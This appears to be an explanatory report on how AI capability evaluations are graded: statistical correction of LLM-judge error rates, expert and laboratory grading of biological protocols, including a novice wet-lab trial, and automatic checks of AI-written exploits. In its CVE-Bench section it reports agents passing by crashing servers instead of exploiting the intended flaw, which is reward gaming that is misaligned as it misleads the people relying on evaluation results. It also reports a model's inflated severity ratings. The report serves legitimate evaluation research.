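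The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.7 turns every point of error in the observed rate into 1.4 points. If the grader were close to guessing, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, each point would become ten. Evaluators also have to estimate the error rates from a limited number of expert grades. If the true specificity in the example were 0.85 instead of 0.80, an observed 27% would mean a true rate of 16%. A specificity estimate based on 180 bad outputs could easily be off by that 0.05.

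Machine-grading more outputs doesn't remove the uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of a model's outputs. Because this grader passes 30% of bad outputs, it could produce that result even if every output were bad. Even with unlimited machine grades, narrowing the 95% confidence interval to less than 10 points takes about 200 expert-graded outputs.

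### When the grader is easier on one model

When comparing models, correcting with error rates from earlier tests works only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose models A and B both have a true pass rate of 50%, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but A's bad outputs are more polished, so its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. The observed pass rates are 60% and 55%. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.8 gives 57% and 50%, which widens the false gap from 5 points to 7. Even if A's true rate were only 45%, its corrected rate would be 53%, still ahead of B's.

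*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example using multiple-choice questions, whose correct answers are known. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with error rates shared by both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma, against 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confidently wrong result, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

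The research reports graded by Rao and Callison-Burch may show the same problem. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, OpenAI's lead over Grok grew from 4 points to 15, while Google's lead over OpenAI shrank from 7 to 4. If each grader had fixed error rates, changing graders would stretch or shrink every gap between systems by the same factor. With only 65 questions, some of the discrepancy may be chance.

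### Combining a few expert grades with many machine grades

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Experts grade a small random sample of a model's outputs, the machine grades that sample and a much larger one, and the average difference on the small sample corrects the result on the large one:

estimate = machine pass rate − average of (machine verdict − expert verdict)

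Suppose a language model passes 55% of 2,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs, it passes 56% and experts pass 50%. The model's pass rate is 6 points too high on this second sample, so subtracting 6 from 55 gives an estimated expert pass rate of 49% for the 2,000 outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is correct on average for any size of the two samples.

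A refinement described in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the machine's verdicts by a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × machine pass rate + average of (expert verdict − λ × machine verdict)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine's grades. The best λ is higher when the machine's grades track the experts' grades more closely.

The table compares the methods for the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Experts grade 200 outputs and the machine grades another 2,000. The entries are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

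| True pass rate | Expert grades alone | Inverted formula | Prediction-powered, plain | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±4.2 | ±8.2 | ±5.9 | ±3.7 |
| 50% | ±6.9 | ±7.7 | ±5.8 | ±5.1 |

At a true rate of 10%, the plain method is worse than ignoring the machine's 2,000 verdicts, because the many false passes add noise. The best weight helps modestly in both rows. It makes the 200 expert grades as informative as about 360 expert grades alone at a true rate of 50%, and about 250 at 10%. The inverted formula does worst, though Lee and colleagues show that it can beat expert grades alone when the machine is accurate enough. Its main attraction is that evaluators can reuse old error rates for a new model, but Fiedler's biology example shows that this can fail badly.

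Prediction-powered inference can be inaccurate too. In that example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points instead of 4.8, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. The standard version also assumes that evaluators choose in advance which outputs or models to compare. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine the next comparison.

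### Reporting machine-graded results

Many researchers still check that a grader agrees well with people and then treat its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo warns that this produces false discoveries. For many common measures of agreement, the risk in simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent grader has little random noise, so even a slight preference for one model's style looks statistically certain. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using a grader only if the squared correlation between its scores and the experts' is at least 0.4, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. The grader in the table above would reach about 0.5 at a true pass rate of 50% but only 0.22 at 10%, so evaluators who validated it on an easy test would be overconfident in its scores on a hard one.

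Fiedler recommends that reports state whether scores are raw or corrected, how many expert grades the correction used, and whether those grades were for the same models' answers. Reports should also give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and show how much its accuracy differs between the models. If these figures look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for a more favorable correction.

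All of this still requires experts, but they have less to grade. An expert who spends less than 15 minutes on each PaperBench item could check 200 random items from a new model's submissions in less than 50 hours, whereas grading all 20 papers in full could take several hundred hours. The 200 items would be somewhat less informative than 200 separate tasks, because one broken script can make many items in a submission fail.

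## How do graders decide whether a biological protocol would work?

Graders can't test a model's plan for making a dangerous organism the way they can reread a proof or run code, because the attempt would create the danger and would be a crime in many countries. Testing a harmless protocol is possible but slow, and a single attempt is weak evidence, since experiments with living material often fail for reasons unrelated to the instructions. If a sound protocol works 30% of the time for a competent experimenter, five attempts will all fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

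Most graders judge a protocol from its text alone. Two graders can both read it correctly and still disagree because they assume different readers, laboratories or numbers of attempts.

### From answer keys to the laboratory

Evaluators use four kinds of evidence, which can be roughly ranked by how directly they show whether a protocol would work. The more direct kinds cost more.

The most basic method is to compare a model's answers with reference answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks multiple-choice questions that include images. Anthropic reports an average score of 0.221 for experts and a score of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1. SecureBio, one of the organizations behind the test, found in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests, although the results on longer tasks were less conclusive. A model can answer separate questions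 correctly and still fail to combine the answers into a workable plan.

Graders can also check a whole protocol against a rubric. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* used a language model to do this for common laboratory procedures. In preliminary checks, the model graded protocols about as well as human experts. The order of steps was one difficulty in writing the rubrics, because a grader using a rubric that requires one order may fail a protocol that would have worked in another.

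At the second level, experts read the plan and score it as a whole. They can accept an approach that nobody anticipated and notice when a later step undoes an earlier one. But nobody runs the plan afterwards, so experts who are always too generous never find out. They may also fill gaps in the plan from their own experience without noticing that a beginner couldn't.

A third method is a stand-in experiment, in which someone carries out a similar procedure with safe materials. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes work of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where people asked GPT-4o for help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive. However, the stand-in may be easier than the real procedure. A 2025 trial with 153 novices used a harmless virus that biologists generally consider simpler to build than influenza, according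 to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

In the most realistic test, people follow a model's advice in a real laboratory while a comparison group works without it. Only this method captures the effects of poor manual skill, misunderstood instructions and the chance to ask again after a failure. But it tests the model and its users together, so a poor result may mean that the advice was bad or that people asked the wrong questions. It is also slow, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results appear. For dangerous work, even this test relies on a substitute for the real task.

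A result at one level of assessment doesn't guarantee the same result at the next. Experts can rate a plan highly and still see it fail in the lab. A flawed plan can also succeed there because its user notices the problem and asks for a correction.

### Planning studies from 2024

The best-known early studies were on the second rung. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Graders scored the written answers from 0 to 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

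OpenAI also treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. On most questions, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences weren't significant. A cut-off makes sense because an answer that rises from 3 to 4 probably still wouldn't work, while one that rises from 7 to 8 might. But the choice of 8 was a judgment by people who had never seen any of these answers tried.

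In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams play attackers. Some teams had the internet and a language model, and others had only the internet. Experts then scored the written plans separately for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a model were not measurably better. Separate scores are useful because a scientifically sound plan can still be impossible to organize. The study is now poor evidence about current risk because the models it used were far weaker than those of 2026.

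### What experts score now

Anthropic still relies heavily on expert readers. Besides the feasibility scale, its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 use an uplift scale, which measures how much the model adds to what a person could do anyway. A score of 0 means the model adds nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it provides insights that few experts in the world could.

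The median rating from the biology experts was 2, and no expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. The chemists were more divided. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

Experts rated the catastrophic scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible, but they were partly grading their own work because they had guided the model toward those scenarios. When Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise with the same model, their plans were rated only marginally feasible because of significant gaps. A feasibility score therefore depends as much on the person using the model as on the model itself.

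Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise, which let experts grade an ambitious plan without anyone designing a weapon. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

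Anthropic interprets this as evidence that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. That may be right, and seven of the nine participants asked said the task would have been impossible without the model. But the graders would also have had trouble telling the teams apart if the important differences didn't show in the written plans. The specialists noticed a technical tradeoff that the model failed to mention, and such details can decide whether a plan works. Five teams and no field trial are too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

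Some automatic tests seem too far removed from biology to keep. Anthropic plans to retire one in which models design DNA fragments, because it increasingly doubts that high-scoring designs would function. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets in that test, but given those doubts, the result is weak evidence of its ability either way.

Counts of critical failures come closer to measuring whether a protocol would work. The averages in *Section 2*, 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, suggest that most of the protocols in that virology trial would have failed. If failures occurred independently and at random, the share of protocols without any would be about 1.4% (e⁻⁴·³) with the newer model and 0.14% (e⁻⁶·⁶) with the older one. A drop of a third in the average could therefore mean ten times as many workable protocols. Failures probably cluster in the weaker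 protocols, so these percentages are only illustrative. Publishing the number of protocols with no critical failures would be more useful than publishing the average.

Expert impressions also weigh heavily in the overall judgment. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce specialists in developing novel weapons, partly because it made mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Reviewers found scaling errors of tenfold or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. In June 2026, Anthropic had called the same judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In November, it again concluded that its latest model, Mythos 5.2, could not replace these specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

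OpenAI's assessments similarly combine written tests with outside experts. OpenAI worked with industry experts on tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model trained for biology, including tests of its help with laboratory protocols. In its safety evaluations, the model reached OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability but not the Critical one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that another OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although a human still had to supply some of the judgment.

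### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a study in which Active Site gave people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to do real molecular biology in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

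The five tasks, all with harmless materials, were measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which imitates the main steps of building a virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no method, so they had to work out a procedure and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

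Instruments measured what the participants had made, so graders didn't have to decide whether a plan looked plausible. Two couriers collected samples labeled with secret codes, and staff tested samples from both groups together. Neither the staff nor the statisticians knew who had used AI. Measuring the samples blind removed any temptation to reward well-written advice or favor one group.

But people still had to set the pass marks, and Active Site changed some of them. On the second day, it added an easier pipetting standard because too few people could move on to the later tasks. After the study, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, to match what its own staff could achieve with the small quantities of material supplied. It did this before learning which participants had used AI, so it couldn't have chosen the new mark to help either group. However,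 the change affects how to interpret the absolute success rates.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

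Active Site had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which makes it weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The trial gives much better evidence about how many novices could finish with AI's help than about the ratio between the groups. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Under these conditions, the models of mid-2025 clearly didn't enable even a quarter of novices to complete the sequence. For a safety assessment, that may be more useful than the ratio.

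The main outcome, completing the core sequence, also depends on a handful of the most capable participants, so it doesn't measure the average novice's ability. If success at each task had been independent, multiplying the three success rates would give about 2% for the AI group and 1% for the other. The actual rates were several times higher, so the same few people tended to succeed at all three tasks, partly because the rules required participants to succeed with cells before attempting the virus. Fourteen people with AI and nine without it produced the virus, but only four of the 14 completed all three tasks, compared with five of the nine.

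The individual tasks give some evidence that AI helped. The evidence was strongest for growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session, where 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Success at growing cells was one of four secondary outcomes, and the P values aren't adjusted for testing several, so the result deserves moderate confidence. The differences on the other tasks could easily be due to chance.

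AI looks even more helpful when the tasks are broken into steps. The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps, or 16 of 17 by the count in Active Site's summary, and fell behind only at the end of DNA assembly. But these steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a lead at the start can carry through to the end.

Some steps also required very little, such as reporting that you had started or asking for materials, even the wrong ones. For DNA assembly, the AI group made its first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the other group. The comparison also depended on the cut-off. About 13% of each group met the strict intermediate standard for producing the virus, but the AI group did better on the looser standard used in the count of steps. The results by step support the claim that AI helped people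 start and get further. Hong and colleagues suggest that such people may be more likely to finish eventually, but the trial ended too soon to test that.

In a later analysis, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate was higher because the statistical model also used results from the tasks on which the AI group did better. Using those results is reasonable if AI helps with each task to a similar degree, but the participants' conversations with the AI models suggest that it doesn't. The AI models gave them usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and materials for DNA assembly.

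### Experts' predictions and the results

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its main outcome. They included 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the results.

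| Median prediction | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate. Perhaps people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how many ways a beginner can fail. With only 17 virologists, the difference between them and the other respondents wasn't statistically significant, but they were still the least accurate group in most of Parry and colleagues' resampling checks.

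However, the virologists overestimated novices much more than they overestimated the effect of AI. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. The virologists' factor was closer to the observed ratio of 0.79 and almost exactly matched the later estimate of 1.32. So an expert's judgment that a model adds little may deserve more trust than their judgment that a beginner could carry out the plan.

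These predictions were about groups of people and were made without reading any participant's protocol, so they don't show how well experts can tell which protocols would work. They are still a reason to be careful with any scale that requires an expert to imagine a novice doing the lab work.

### How much does hands-on skill explain?

Many critics think that paper grading makes models look more dangerous than they are. Hong and colleagues argue that written tests leave out hands-on skill, citing Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI. People learn much laboratory knowledge by watching and doing, and a grader can't tell from a protocol whether its reader has this tacit knowledge. At the end of the trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

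Scale Labs and its partners found that novices with AI outscored trained experts on several written biosecurity tasks. But in Active Site's laboratory, about 95% of novices with AI failed to complete the core sequence. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so they don't give a precise measure of the gap between written and laboratory performance, but they do show that strong written answers don't guarantee success in the laboratory.

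Hands-on skill may explain less of this gap than it first appears, though. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Active Site had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. AI also seemed to help most on this task. The models failed most visibly in DNA assembly, where their written advice was wrong, and a competent expert could have caught many of those errors on paper. Some of the overrating may therefore come from grading answers to questions that experts wrote, since novices ask vaguer questions and can't recognize a bad reply. Experts could check this cheaply by grading transcripts of real novices' conversations with the models.

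The trial may also have underestimated what a determined user could get from the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of cells or equipment might have helped. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have improved results much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because novices' skill at getting help from AI will probably change, and specialized biology models and added tools could make that help more useful. General models have also become much stronger since the trial.

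The opposite criticism is that grading on paper makes models look less capable than they are, because graders reject unfamiliar methods that would work. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in the automatic scoring of its DNA design test, and RAND's difficulty with the order of steps could have the same effect. Human experts may also make this error, since an unfamiliar method can look like a mistake. The chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 might have done so, or the score might have been correct.

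There is little evidence that experts mark models down in this way. The virologists' forecasts suggest that experts err toward optimism, although a virologist could overestimate beginners and still distrust an unusual method. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely came up with new ideas and kept returning to the same design, so graders may not have had many unfamiliar routes to reject. The problem would be more serious with a more inventive model, which is the kind evaluators would most want to recognize early.

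A direct test would be to collect harmless protocols written by models, have experts grade them on paper, and then have technicians run each one several times, including those the experts had failed. If the technicians ran only the protocols that passed, they would find the ones experts had overrated but miss the workable ones experts had rejected.

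## How do graders decide whether an exploit would work?

Graders can test an exploit by installing the target software on an isolated computer and running the exploit against it. The test takes minutes, can be repeated as often as necessary and harms no one, so exploits seem much easier to grade than biological protocols. But a successful run shows only that the exploit worked on that computer, and most disputes about AI-written exploits are about what this implies for the computers people use.

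A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to get around its security. Crashes, in which a program stops because something went wrong, often lead researchers to vulnerabilities, but many are just a nuisance. A proof of concept is an input that triggers a flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that it shows only that someone can reach the bug, which may be of no use to an attacker. For grading purposes, a working exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to give an attacker an ability that the target's security should deny them, such as reading private files or running their own code. Whether an exploit works therefore depends on the target. The same file might take over one computer but only crash a program on another with stronger defenses.

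### What an automatic check verifies

In the simplest check, the grader runs the model's output on two versions of a program, one with the flaw and one in which the developers have fixed it. If only the unfixed version crashes, the output has almost certainly triggered that flaw. This rules out invented flaws, but it doesn't distinguish harmless crashes from dangerous ones. An output that crashes both versions fails the check, even though it may have revealed a second flaw that nobody has fixed.

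Some graders therefore rate how serious a crash is. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic test with about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and five tiers, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Claude Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest tier, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the lowest two tiers and gained full control ten times. Counting crashes alone would make Mythos look two or three times as good as Opus, but would not show that only Mythos gained full control.

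A stronger check is to plant a secret, called a flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. ExploitGym, a benchmark built from 898 fixed vulnerabilities, generates its flags during the test so that models can't have memorized them. A language model also judges whether each attempt used the intended vulnerability. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6 captured 36, 15 of them through the intended flaw. Mythos captured about six times as many flags as Opus in total, and about ten times as many through the intended flaw. The intended-flaw count better measures whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability, but the total is probably a better guide to danger, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

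*ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, combines both kinds of check. It covers 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and gives partial credit for 16 capabilities. For the lower tiers, a program compares the patched and unpatched versions of V8. For the higher ones, the exploit has to pass a new challenge several times, with V8's memory arranged differently each time. In a later audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 outputs that relied on a fixed memory address, none of which had received credit.

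### Two Firefox exploits, then 181

Anthropic's 2026 Firefox results show how much test conditions matter. In March, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox during two weeks of work with Mozilla, the browser's developer. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had submitted. An exploit passed if it could read and write a local file on the target, as an attacker would. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000.

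In April, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 runs. Both models faced the same kind of test, so this is good evidence that Mythos was far better at writing exploits, but much weaker evidence that it could have broken into ordinary people's computers.

The target was an imitation of the part of Firefox 147 that handles web content. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defenses, including the sandbox, which confines a web page's code so that a flaw there doesn't expose the rest of the computer. Anthropic called the two Opus exploits "crude" and said that Firefox's full set of defenses would have stopped them. Firefox 148 had fixed all the flaws used in the test. Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports, so many of the 181 successes must have been against the same flaws.

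The missing sandbox doesn't explain the whole result. Carlini and colleagues also report an exploit that combined four browser vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes, but they withheld the details. ExploitBench gives outsiders better evidence because it keeps V8's own sandbox on. Mythos gained full control of V8 with 21 of the 41 flaws, and the only other model on the public scoreboard to gain full control did so with two. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley verified the results and transcripts it gave them. Full control of V8 still gives an attacker control of only something like one browser tab, so taking over the computer would require a further step.

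### Versions, defenders and second chances

A model in a test usually has an exact copy of its target, or at least the target's version number. Carlini and colleagues note that recompiling the core of an operating system with different settings would probably break the exploits they describe. This matters more for a company's server with unusual settings than for a browser that updates itself, since millions of people have the same version of the browser.

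Nobody monitors the target in tests like these either, so a model can crash it repeatedly without losing points. On a real network, repeated crashes might lead someone to investigate and disconnect the machine. An attacker who needs to stay hidden for a week has a harder task than one who only has to retrieve a flag.

How often a model writes an exploit also differs from how often the finished exploit works. Opus succeeded in only about one in a hundred Firefox runs, but an attacker could discard the failures in private and keep the successes, at a cost of about $2,000 each. An unreliable exploit is a bigger obstacle. If it works one time in five, five independent tries would raise the chance of success from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), provided the target recovers each time and nobody notices. Cheng and colleagues explain that attackers may get only one attempt, so stability is critical to exploits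 that people buy and sell. For one V8 flaw, Mythos wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones depended on luck.

### When the grader is wrong

Automatic checks can also give credit for attacks that never happened. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether passing a test requires the ability it is supposed to measure and whether the grader recognizes success correctly. They found grading flaws in seven of ten popular benchmarks. They also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. Correcting the errors there reduced overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the problems.

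*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes how graders could give credit for exploits that hadn't worked. In nine tasks, the grader checked the database's log for a certain command, which could appear there even if the database never ran it. Requiring agents to retrieve actual data lowered success rates by up to 32.5 points. In three other tasks, agents were supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but they got credit for contacting it themselves. Fixing that lowered success rates by up to 10 points. In two tasks, a failed login counted as a success.

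These drops can't apply to the score for the whole benchmark. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so regrading nine of them can lower the total by at most 22.5 points. If the 32.5-point drop is for those nine tasks alone, the total would fall by about 7 points. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that the best agent in the original tests scored only 12.5%, so a 7-point drop would still be large.

People may keep using the old version of a benchmark after a correction is published. *CyberEvolver* lists a 90% score for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026, months after the checklist's findings appeared. That score was measured on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. The model may be strong enough to do well on the corrected version too, but this score doesn't establish that, and comparing it with scores on version 2 would be misleading.

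Audits of the runs have found further errors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its logs for cases where models had passed by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the agent had succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

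Some graders are much more reliable. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can be led to write insecure software, reran 100 successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them. If 3% of the successes had been false, a sample of 100 would contain no false ones only about 5% of the time, so the true rate of false successes is probably below 3%. However, the sample covered only the five most common types of flaw. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested language-model graders that check reports on cryptocurrency programs against known flaws. The graders accepted all 120 valid findings and between one and three of 120 wrong ones. These cases were constructed for the test, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

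### Real flaws that do little harm

Not every real flaw is dangerous. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 Firefox reports were true positives, because a tool that detects memory errors can separate real bugs from invented ones. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that only 22 were security flaws, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. The other 90 or so were ordinary crashes and logic errors. The model's success rate was 100%, 20% or 12.5%, depending on whether the grader counts bugs, vulnerabilities or serious vulnerabilities.

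Anthropic has since used its models to search for flaws in open-source software on a large scale and has paid outside security firms to check the findings. Claude rates each finding's severity, and the firms then assign their own ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that the experts' ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of 198 cases. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from May, reports lower agreement. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, reviewers judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

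By November, the firms had given exactly the same rating as Claude to 88.0% of 1,868 findings, according to a dashboard published by Anthropic (2026). Agreement was lower for the 302 findings that Claude rated critical. The firms kept that rating for 170, lowered 110 to high, and lowered 22 to medium or low. A developer that used its model's own ratings to count the critical flaws it had found would therefore overstate the total considerably.

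On the same dashboard, the firms agreed that 96% of the findings Claude had rated high or critical belonged in one of those two categories, compared with 62.4% in May. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the samples differ. The May figure includes findings that turned out not to be real. The November figure covers only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, less than a third of those the firms had confirmed. Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious flaws, so findings the firms had downgraded were probably less likely to be included. The May figure is therefore the safer guide to how far to trust Claude's rating of a new finding.

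The software's maintainers judged the findings even more harshly. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers know how people use their software, which may explain some of the difference. They may also prefer to think that their own bugs are minor. Garrity complained in an earlier article, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), that Anthropic publishes severity ratings without the measurements behind them, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

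Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. These counts are weak evidence of false findings. Fixes take time, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry can count as withdrawn merely because someone edited its details. A better reason for caution is that "real" findings include bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. By November, the firms had judged 94.2% of 6,376 findings to be real, but maintainers had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 reported to them. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable but delayed sign of impact.

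In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each report so that readers can later confirm the report existed at the time. But Carlini and colleagues concede that readers can't tell from a fingerprint what a file contains, or even whether it is empty. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results partly address Schneier's objection by giving outsiders a way to compare models. However, they measure how well models exploit known flaws, so they don't settle whether Mythos is better at finding new ones.

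### What curl's maintainers accepted

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with over 20 billion installations, have published unusually detailed verdicts on AI-written reports. On February 1, 2026, they stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because they were getting too many junk reports. By April, junk reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that 15–16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI reports surged. The number of reports had roughly doubled since 2025. Maintainers of about 30 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026).

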